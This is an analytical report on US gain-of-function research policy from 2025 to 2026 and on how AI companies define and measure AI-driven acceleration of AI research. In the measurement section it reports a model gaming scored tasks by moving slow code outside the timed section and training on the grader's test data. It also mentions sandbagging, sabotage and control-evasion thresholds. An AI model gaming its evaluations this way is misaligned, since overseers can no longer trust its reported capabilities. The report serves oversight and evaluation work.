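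The order required agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research, so someone had to decide which projects qualified. Memoli's instruction lowered the standard of evidence by suspending any project that could qualify. NIAID also started with a broad reading in 2014, but it narrowed that reading within months. Pausing projects before deciding whether they qualify is a sensible precaution if the decision comes soon, but in 2025 nobody could decide until OSTP had finished its policy.

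By July 2025 the NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, and Memoli had listed another 172 for possible suspension in a letter to the White House, according to press reports cited by the Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis. The group counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those suspended. The NIH had flagged 12 of these under the outcome about drug resistance and evading detection. Most of the 22 used common techniques to find the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and some aimed to weaken the bacterium.

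The Treatment Action Group has a stake in these grants, but its main complaint is well supported. The 2024 policy specifically excluded the tuberculosis bacterium from the Category 1 list. The group also cited a Washington Post report that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers considered safe. The NIH's statement confirms that he overrode the reviewers' shorter list. ASM (2025), the main US society of microbiologists, told the NIH's director in a letter on behalf of 40 organisations that the stop-work orders covered experiments that tuberculosis researchers had conducted safely for more than 40 years.

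The danger of drug-resistant tuberculosis is a poor reason to pause the whole field, because resistant strains already circulate and the research is meant to find ways of treating them. The disease is still serious, and the harm that could follow if a strain resistant to a major drug escaped from a laboratory is a reason to check containment and to avoid creating resistance to the last useful drugs.

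The suspensions lasted far longer than the order's timetable implied. In a 28 July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH said that everything it had identified as potentially dangerous gain-of-function research remained paused. It did not say how many projects had been restored.

### The replacement policy of July 2026

OSTP's 120-day deadline passed on 2 September 2025. The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The strategy for research without federal funding was due by 1 November 2025, but the new policy leaves that subject for an interagency working group to explore.

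The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A project meets the new definition if it aims for, produces or has a "substantial risk" of producing one of the seven outcomes, and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy also creates a middle category of "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which "could potentially result" in one of the outcomes and could have the same consequences. Agencies may fund work in this category if a new federal board has reviewed it to make sure it does not meet the stricter definition.

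The phrase "substantial risk" closes the gap in the order, because a laboratory that foresees a dangerous result is now covered even if it does not want that result. But the drafters did not define the phrase. They kept the 2024 explanation of a "non-trivial likelihood" almost word for word and attached it to a different phrase, "has the potential". Scientists must stop work if it "has the potential to meet the definition of potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, so a reviewer has to estimate the probability that the work meets a definition that itself depends on probability.

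The policy's explanation of "significant negative societal consequences" includes a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals, trade losses in an important farm commodity, and combined damage to areas such as health care, energy, hunting and fishing. This explanation matters because "biological agent" now includes any microbe that can harm any living organism. A virus that infects only bacteria fits that description. Scientists routinely change which bacteria such viruses attack, and that change is one of the seven outcomes. The work stays out of review only because it lacks serious consequences.

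The tuberculosis experiment is harder to classify. The scientist is deliberately seeking resistance, so the project cannot belong in the middle category, where the outcome is merely possible. The government cannot fund the experiment if the resistant strain could have significant consequences; otherwise, it needs no federal review. A footnote allows officials to weigh a project's contribution to treatments and vaccines against the possible harm, and much tuberculosis research may depend on how generously they interpret it.

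NIH's *Announcement* (2026) presented the policy as the first explicit prohibition of this research. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, described the main change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the consequences of research. NSABB had recommended dropping the list in 2023, but at that time the rules sent projects to review. A vague definition causes more problems when the research it covers is banned. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some scientists who wanted tighter rules feared the wording would complicate matters. ASM objected that the policy would hamper work on infectious disease. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* for spending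 on safer facilities and training instead.

Under the new procedure, the lead scientist on every federal life-science proposal must state in writing whether it meets either definition. If it might, the scientist and the institution's committee must analyse its risks and benefits before applying. Committees will therefore spend time on proposals that never win a grant. In 2014, universities persuaded officials to drop a similar idea.

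Scientists who think that their work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. EcoHealth Alliance's disputed mouse result, which it disclosed in an annual report, shows why the government wanted a fast deadline. Failure "to recognize and report" an unexpected case can lead to the five-year funding ban, even when experts might disagree about whether the case qualifies. The safest response is therefore to report almost anything.

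The policy addresses the worst weakness of the 2017 framework, which had no outside check on proposals that were not referred for review. The new board may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not covered. If it uses this power and publishes the results, outsiders could learn for the first time how often dangerous projects go unreviewed.

Purely computational work, including using software to design new organisms, is mostly exempt until someone proposes to build the result. OSTP is to convene a group to monitor research that combines biology and AI.

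The board was due by 18 October 2026. Agencies had to issue their guidance by 17 November, although another passage in the policy allows them two more months. The paused projects cannot move forward until both the board and the guidance exist. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* web page still described the projects as paused in September.

### An independent board

Critics of the earlier rules had long objected that the agencies paying for dangerous research also decided whether it needed review. Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act would give that decision to a new life sciences research security board within the executive branch, and agencies could not fund high-risk research without the board's approval.

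The bill was before the Senate in May 2025. The 2026 policy set up a different board and did not mention the bill, which suggests that Congress had not passed it by then. The policy's "independent third-party review body" is weaker than its name implies. The funding agencies establish it, its members may include government officials, and it can only make recommendations, usually within 90 days. It must publish its members' names and an annual report on its recommendations, neither of which HHS published for its committee under the 2017 framework. But a later president could abolish it as easily as Trump replaced the 2024 policy, without the act of Congress needed to abolish a board created by statute.

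Paul's board would make the reviewers more independent, but its members would still have to decide what counts as high-risk without a clearer definition. A board with a veto might read the words as broadly as the NIH did in 2025. The case for the board is stronger if the worry is that a funder will overlook danger in projects it likes, as many people suspected the NIH of doing after 2017.

### Canada's licences

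The 2026 policy still works mainly through federal funding. A company that receives none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy, although ignoring it could count against the company if it later applies for federal funds. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US has no overarching laboratory biosafety law with enforceable penalties, and that the select agent rules are the main partial exception.

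Canada has had such a law in full force since December 2015. Under its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, almost anyone who works with a human pathogen above the lowest risk group needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada, whoever funds the work. The agency can inspect laboratories, and serious breaches are crimes. As with the US select agent rules, the requirements depend first on what a laboratory holds, which an inspector can check, but the Act covers far more organisms.

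A licence is a much less precise way to judge experiments. Research organisations must describe how they will oversee risks, including dual-use risks, but they largely decide for themselves whether a particular project is too dangerous. The University of Alberta team published its synthesis of horsepox in 2018, more than two years after the law was fully in force.

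## 2023 to 2026: how AI companies worded their research-acceleration thresholds

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, had no threshold for research acceleration, but it had one for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. In October 2024 the company concluded that this ability, at the level it had described, did not justify stronger safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons for the addition: AI might improve too quickly and unpredictably for the company to evaluate new dangers in time, and a model that could do AI research might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

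### From one junior researcher to a doubled rate of progress

In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold in two. Under version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It reached the upper level, AI R&D-5, if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling is growth in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. If a new method lets a company train an equally good model with a third of the computing power, the company's effective compute triples even if it buys no chips.

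Anthropic planned to rule out both thresholds by showing that a model could not yet do a wide range of easier software tasks, ones that take a person two to eight hours. Once a model could do those, the company had to test for the thresholds themselves. Staff had to make the case that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, and if they could not, the company would act as though the model had reached it.

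In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower level, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than the company would like (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, the company rewrote the whole policy and dropped the entry-level test.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had a single research threshold, which applied if the company determined that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This wording also reversed the burden of proof by requiring Anthropic to determine that a model had reached the threshold, so an ambiguous model that would have counted as above the threshold in January could count as below it in March. Part of the old lower level survived in a separate threshold for sabotage, which applies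 once it is plausible that heavily used AI systems could sabotage the company's work with catastrophic results.

Readers soon noticed that compressing two years into one could refer either to the rate of progress or to researchers' productivity. In April 2026, version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy specified the rate of progress. Anthropic described the update as minor, but this threshold was much higher than the one implied by the productivity interpretation.

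Version 3.4 followed in July and excluded the case in which AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic reasoned that the two effects might continue to cancel out. The exclusion fits the company's aim of catching the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. But it is harder to square with the threshold's opening sentence, which still refers to AI that can "dramatically accelerate" the work of large research teams, as AI would have done in the excluded case.

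### Replacing the whole research staff

Under version 3.4, Anthropic's models can reach the threshold in either of two ways. One is a substitution test, which requires that the models be able to fully replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive costs, which the policy defines as "within a factor of 5".

If those employees cost $1 billion a year, AI that could do all their work for $4 billion would meet the test, but AI that needed $6 billion would not. Allowing for a higher cost makes sense because a company racing its competitors might pay four times as much for researchers who work day and night. But the policy does not specify which costs to count. If the company also spends $5 billion a year on computing power for experiments, people and experiments together cost $6 billion. AI researchers costing $10 billion would be ten times as expensive as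 the people, but would bring the total to $15 billion, only 2.5 times as much as before.

This is a far stricter test than replacing one entry-level researcher, because an AI system would fail it if even one employee were indispensable. It is also hypothetical, so someone has to judge how Anthropic would manage if it dismissed staff.

The comparison group will also change. As models take over more of the coding, the remaining staff will spend their time on whatever the models do badly, so replacing them will become harder even as the models improve. Anthropic avoided this problem in its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which it rewrote in May 2026. That threshold depends on whether a well-funded team could use a model to do work that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require one of a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic could have kept the comparison fixed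 in its research threshold in a similar way, for example by referring to the jobs its researchers did in 2023.

### Doubling the rate of progress

Anthropic's models also reach the threshold if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. To meet this condition, the company must "observe or expect" a rate of progress in overall AI capabilities that is double each of two baselines: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.

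Suppose an index of AI capabilities rose by 10 points a year during its fastest three generations before AI contributed much, and Anthropic thinks it would now rise by only 6 points a year without AI. To meet the threshold, the index would have to rise by 20 points a year. A rise of 14 would not be enough, because it is more than double 6 but less than double 10. If a surge in spending on chips meant that the index would rise by 15 points a year even without AI, the threshold would be 30.

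Using three generations prevents one lucky release from setting the baseline too high. But the more AI contributes, the further back the company must go to find three generations developed without much AI help, and models that old may be hard to compare with new ones. The expected rate without AI is even harder to establish. The policy also doesn't specify an index of overall capabilities, so the company must choose one, and in 2026 researchers still disagreed about how to measure acceleration.

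The word "expect" allows the company to act on a forecast. US biosecurity officials used "reasonably anticipated" for the same purpose in 2006 and took 18 years to explain how likely a result had to be. Anthropic's wording doesn't specify this either, so it could require a doubling to be more likely than not, or only a serious possibility. It also sets no time limit, so a confident forecast of a doubling in 2030 might count as much as one for next month. These questions became practical in late 2026, when Anthropic reported that its threshold had been met.

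The policy also requires it to be plausible that the automation of research, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity, explains much of the doubling. Plausibility is an easy standard to meet, and a sensible one, because no one can observe how the company would have progressed without AI.

The final clause is more demanding because it requires that continuing the trend seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration". If automation doubled the rate of progress and the rate then stayed at that level for five years, this would not cross the threshold on a strict reading, even though those five years would bring ten years' worth of AI progress and whatever dangers came with it. Anthropic can defend the clause as a way to distinguish a one-off improvement from a runaway process, but when progress first doubles, nobody will know which of the two is happening.

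### Why a doubled rate means 81 times

Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. In a baseline year, the computing power used for training triples and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Over two such years it grows 81-fold. Doubling the rate fits that two-year growth into one year, so effective compute must grow about 81-fold in a year, rather than 18-fold.

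AI researchers mostly speed up algorithmic progress, because they cannot quickly build chip factories or power stations. If they double the rate of algorithmic progress, one year brings two years' worth of improvement, or 3 × 3 = 9 times. Computing power still grows by 3 times, so effective compute grows by 3 × 9 = 27 times.

To compare 27 with the baseline of 9, one has to ask how many baseline years it represents. Because growth multiplies, the answer is a ratio of logarithms:

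log 27 ÷ log 9 = 1.5

So if computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress makes overall progress only 1.5 times as fast. The rate of algorithmic progress has to triple for overall progress to double.

| Rate of algorithmic progress | Gain from algorithms in a year | Growth in effective compute | Overall rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 times | 9 times | Baseline |
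| 2 times the baseline | 9 times | 27 times | 1.5 times the baseline |
| 3 times the baseline | 27 times | 81 times | 2 times the baseline |
| 9 times the baseline | 19,683 times | 59,049 times | 5 times the baseline |

The result depends on how much of the baseline comes from algorithms. If computing power grew fourfold a year and algorithms improved only twofold, the rate of algorithmic progress would have to quadruple. The policy is also about overall capabilities, which may not rise at the same rate as effective compute.

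The same arithmetic shows why the April clarification mattered. Suppose that doubling researchers' productivity makes algorithms improve only 1.4 times as fast. Effective compute would then grow about 14-fold a year, which is 1.2 times the baseline rate. Someone who read the threshold as a doubling of productivity would say the company had crossed it, but under the clarified wording the company would be only a fifth of the way from the baseline rate to double that rate.

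### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is equivalent to giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. This threshold measures how much a model helps researchers, a meaning Anthropic rejected for its own threshold. A laboratory could meet it with only a modest change in the overall rate of progress, so it is suitable as an early warning. In July 2026 OpenAI judged that none of the three models in its new GPT-5.6 family reached High (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

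A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, and its example of the shortened time is four weeks, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

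Producing a generation of model improvement in one-fifth of the time means progressing at five times the baseline rate. To reach that rate under the growth figures in Anthropic's example, with computing power growing as usual, algorithms would have to improve nine times as fast as normal. The comparison is rough because OpenAI counts model generations, which have no fixed size, but it suggests how far apart a twofold and a fivefold test are.

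### Does OpenAI's test come too late?

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 essay, argues that both indicators for Critical come too late. A model that does AI research better than the best people leaves little time to prepare. The one-fifth test requires several months of evidence, and by the essay's estimate, about three years' worth of progress would accumulate in that time. At exactly five times the old pace, six months would bring two and a half years of progress, and progress made while research was speeding up to that pace would add more.

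The delay could be shorter than this if "sustainably for several months" describes a pace that the company could keep up for that long. OpenAI could then declare a model Critical after its first four-week generation. The High level is also meant to give earlier notice. OpenAI chose it because research may be starting to accelerate at that point, and by then it wants to have made significant progress on the safety and security work that a Critical model would need.

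Even so, the criticism is hard to answer from within OpenAI's own framework, which tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The danger must be:

- plausible, with an identifiable path from the AI's ability to the harm;
- measurable, with tests that closely track the potential for harm;
- severe, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
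- net new, so that nobody could cause the same harm with the tools available in, say, 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable, so that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to repair it.

The last criterion conflicts with the lagging indicator. Waiting for months of evidence is reasonable if people can correct a mistake afterwards, but OpenAI gave self-improvement its own category partly because people might not be able to correct one.

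The second criterion is also awkward because, in the same explanation, OpenAI described the danger as a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". The essay points out that the framework does not define a generational improvement, explain how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent, or specify how many months count as several. The framework also has no test for a superhuman research scientist.

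The essay's statistical argument is weaker. It cites a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months from the research organisation Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly training algorithms become more efficient, and suggests that a fivefold acceleration might be lost in this kind of uncertainty. But the top of that range is only about three times the bottom, and a fivefold change would stand out more easily than a twofold one. The argument therefore counts more against Anthropic's threshold than against OpenAI's. A lower threshold can give an earlier warning, but it relies on a smaller and less certain signal.

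The essay also objects that OpenAI certifies itself. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), but none for self-improvement. Under its framework, OpenAI commits to outside evaluation only if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing and a suitable evaluator is available.

The essay proposes halting development once a model's "time horizon", as evaluated by an independent body, passes two months. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes with about a 50% success rate. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs to produce a paper for a leading AI conference, though the essay calls the figure somewhat arbitrary. This threshold would be clearer than "superhuman", and an outsider could check it. But it measures success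 at tasks, so a model could pass it in a laboratory where slow experiments still limited the pace of research.

### Google DeepMind's two levels

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, included a numerical example that the company later removed. The lower of its two levels for machine-learning research covered models that could significantly accelerate work at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In Anthropic's example, tripling that pace is just enough to double the overall rate of progress.

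In the framework's September 2025 version, a model reaches the "acceleration" level if it "has been used" to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rates. The framework doesn't specify how many times faster. Unlike Anthropic's threshold, which includes the word "expect", this one covers only acceleration that has already happened. Even if a company foresaw a large acceleration from a model it had just trained, the model would stay below the level until the acceleration occurred.

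The "automation" level is a substitution test. A model reaches it if it can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable "all-inclusive" costs. "All-inclusive" makes it clearer which costs to count than Anthropic's factor of 5 does. "Any team" is less clear. It could mean at least one team, which might be easy to meet if some team does routine work, or every team, which would be close to Anthropic's test.

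### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

| Threshold | Main response in the policy | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2025, AI R&D-4 | Security against thieves without state backing, and a written case that the company has dealt with the risk of misaligned goals | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic 2025, AI R&D-5 | At least enough security to stop state-level thieves, and probably a similar written case | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
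| Anthropic, July 2026 | The company's own plan, plus recommendations for the whole industry | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, High | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI, Critical | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
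| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A reviewed argument for safety before release or large-scale internal use | Internal governance bodies |

Anthropic's current policy requires less of the company than its 2025 policy did. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that nobody would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it, even with the backing of a leading state. It also recommends making this argument about the developer's own insiders, including its chief executive, and arguing that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. The 2025 policy made security against states a condition for training or deploying an AI R&D-5 model. Anthropic now says it cannot promise to meet the new recommendations unless other developers do the same.

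The company does promise a plan that includes ambitious research projects on security, central records of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for suspicious behaviour, systematic tests of its models' goals, and Risk Reports with at least one outside reviewer. These measures are useful, but the company was going to take many of them anyway, and it had launched the security projects by April 2026.

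In two situations, Anthropic could still have to delay a model that crosses the threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer had a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for safety, it would delay until it matched their precautions. Anthropic concedes that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies. In the most likely case, a close race between secretive companies, the policy does not require a delay, although Anthropic says it remains free to pause.

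OpenAI's response to a Critical model is more drastic on paper, but its framework calls for a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not specified them when it published the framework. Specifying them would not be enough, because other passages require a Critical model to have adequate safeguards during development. Even so, OpenAI would be setting the conditions for ending its own halt, probably while under pressure to resume.

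On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have Critical cybersecurity abilities. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) described the company's response to this finding and to a separate security incident. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also stopped many other uses of Astra until they met new security rules, but some training continued. OpenAI said it would revise its Preparedness Framework too, although in 2025 it had expected to do so before any model reached Critical. It released Astra in September.

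OpenAI's precautions were substantial, with monitoring alone adding roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. But a Critical finding for self-improvement would be harder to handle with such precautions. Isolated networks can keep a model from attacking other computers, but research acceleration can become dangerous even if the model does only what its developers ask. The most direct way to limit that danger is to do less research with the model, and OpenAI's framework has no rule for how much to reduce it.

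Both companies also leave room to respond to competitors. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that the change will not meaningfully raise overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. The 2026 essay on OpenAI's red line calls this an "escape hatch", which is fair, although the conditions narrow it. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report if a comparison with competitors is a major factor in the decision to proceed.

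None of the three companies gives an outsider the final decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which consists of company leaders, can recommend safeguards or more testing, but senior management may reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

### What the laws cover

Neither California nor New York has a legal threshold for research acceleration. California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Faster research could make all of these more likely, but the law does not count it as an incident. New York's RAISE Act, which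 Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, also focuses on severe harms and sets no limit on the pace of research.

The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It mentions self-improvement, and AI that creates or improves other AI, as possible sources of loss of control. It also lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider, but it leaves developers to define their own tiers of risk.

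OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to comply with the California and EU rules, places self-improvement under loss of control and sets three tiers, none of which mentions the pace of research. The highest tier describes a model that outperforms the most expert people on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can act so stealthily that monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control. A model that sped up AI progress fivefold but was poor at hiding its actions would reach Critical in OpenAI's voluntary framework but might not reach the top tier of this one.

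California's law can still affect these thresholds indirectly. It requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish under it, so a research-acceleration threshold in that framework would become legally binding. But OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose, and Anthropic uses separate compliance documents where the law differs from its voluntary policy. If a threshold appears only in a voluntary policy, the company can probably change or ignore it without breaching this requirement.

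Much of the acceleration could also come from models that a company uses internally before release or never releases. OpenAI's legal framework applies to internal models only in certain cases where they get around oversight. A model that stayed under oversight and was used only by OpenAI's own researchers could therefore fall outside the framework, however much it sped up their work.

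## 2025 to August 2026: attempts to measure how much AI speeds up AI research

To estimate how much AI speeds up their research, developers have relied on indirect evidence: how models do on set research tasks, what staff think, how much code staff produce, whether models can solve problems the company has already solved, and how fast benchmark scores rise. The most direct test would be to take AI away from half of a laboratory's staff for a year and compare the two halves. No AI company is known to have tried this, and a company racing its competitors is unlikely to.

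### Fixed research tasks

Until early 2026, Anthropic tested its models on a set of small research problems that a computer could score. In one, a model receives a program for training a small AI model and must make the program run faster without breaking it. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 52-fold by April 2026.

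Anthropic used these tasks only to rule out danger. A model that cannot improve a small training program surely cannot run a laboratory, so a low score was reassuring. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model can run one, because researchers also have to decide what to work on and whether to believe their results. Once models passed the human scores, Anthropic could no longer use the tasks to rule out danger.

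On one test suite, the designer had set 0.6 as the score below which a model was clearly not equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 in February 2026. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview showed that the model missed only one of the thresholds, the one for writing a compiler, and Anthropic stopped using the results in its decision. In July, Claude Opus 5 missed two, including one for a forecasting task that Mythos Preview had passed.

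The large multiples are also easy to misread because they depend on how inefficient the original program was. When Anthropic started the test from code that was already well optimised, Claude Mythos 5's average speedup fell from about 70-fold to 8-fold. Speeding up one piece of code may also save little time overall. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

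Models can cheat on automatically scored tasks too. Mythos Preview moved the slow part of a program outside the section being timed, and in the forecasting task it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic had to detect the cheating before it could throw out those attempts.

Google also tests its models on set tasks. Its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, reports an average score of 1.27 on RE-Bench, METR's suite of research-engineering problems, where a score of 1 matches the human reference solutions. Google still placed the model below its alert level for AI research. Both companies had models that beat people on such tasks, but neither thought this showed that the models could do a researcher's job.

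METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time, has a similar limit. METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release, put its horizon at about 2 hours 40 minutes, and thought it unlikely to automate AI research (*November 2025 progress report*, 2025). By spring 2026 Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the top of what METR's tasks could measure.

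Models still showed weaknesses on longer and less tidy work. When one user asked Mythos Preview to make some code faster, it finished the useful work, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. In a 24-hour protein-design project, Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs Anthropic requested. One run of an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 and another delivered none, although Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on most of the research tasks.

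### Felt speed and measured speed

A randomised trial by METR in 2025 gave a strong reason to distrust daily users' estimates of how much AI helps, even though these users see these weaknesses for themselves.

METR recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards thought it had cut their time by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

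The slowdown is weak evidence about AI research in 2026 because the trial was small, the developers knew their projects unusually well, and they mostly used models from early 2025. The more important finding is that, even after doing the work, the developers thought AI had helped them when it had slowed them down.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a later, larger experiment with newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to include a small slowdown. METR suspected that the real benefit was larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most. METR decided to change the design of the experiment.

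This problem will probably get worse as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it and those who do will be out of practice. A fair baseline will then be harder to find, while measuring the speedup will matter more.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains than METR measured. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings.

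### The February survey and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gave automated research a "very low" rating, based mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The report stated that none of them thought it could. They said the model had "raw power" but lacked taste and could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself. They estimated that it made them 30% to 700% more productive, with a median of 100%.

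In May, METR (2026) published a review of the argument. It agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Besides the coarse answer options, METR found several faults in how Anthropic had run the survey:

- Five of the 16 had at first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five, but not the people whose answers implied low risk, and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model.
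- One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted this person as a "no".
- The survey opened by telling staff that it would help the company rule a higher danger level in or out, and the key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Sixteen people is a small sample, and some may have had too little experience with the model to judge what it could do with better tools.

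METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the five respondents hard to change their minds, though it had only summaries of the conversations. But following up only the worrying answers can only make the result less worrying. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It also wanted Anthropic to track earlier signs of acceleration, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency.

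METR accepted the low rating largely because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field. The record of public use was good evidence about Opus 4.6, but a company cannot have such a record before it releases a model, and will never have one for a model it does not release.

METR also had access to unpublished material. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not, and made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

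By April, Anthropic had surveyed 18 staff about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it followed up with the respondents, as they had in February, but it did not follow up this time. Before any follow-up, five of 16 people had given worrying answers about Opus 4.6, compared with five of 18 about Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. The survey may be too small to detect the difference between the two models.

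### From more code to faster progress

Companies can count code output without relying on anyone's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged there in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code.

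Lines of code are a poor measure of research, though, and Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. A model may write more lines than a person would for the same task, or do work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but without Claude the company would probably have left most of those errors alone, so Claude did not save four years of research.

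Faster coding can also move the delay to another stage of the work. Anthropic found that people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. Outside critics were unimpressed by this kind of evidence. Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who thought AI companies were joining a "hype train" about self-improvement.

Anthropic used an estimate of how much research speeds up when researchers produce more to convert productivity gains into overall progress. Progress speeds up less than productivity because ideas have to be tested at scale, and faster researchers still have to wait for computing power. In April, Anthropic concluded that a fourfold gain in individual productivity less than doubled the speed of overall progress, and that doubling it this way would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.

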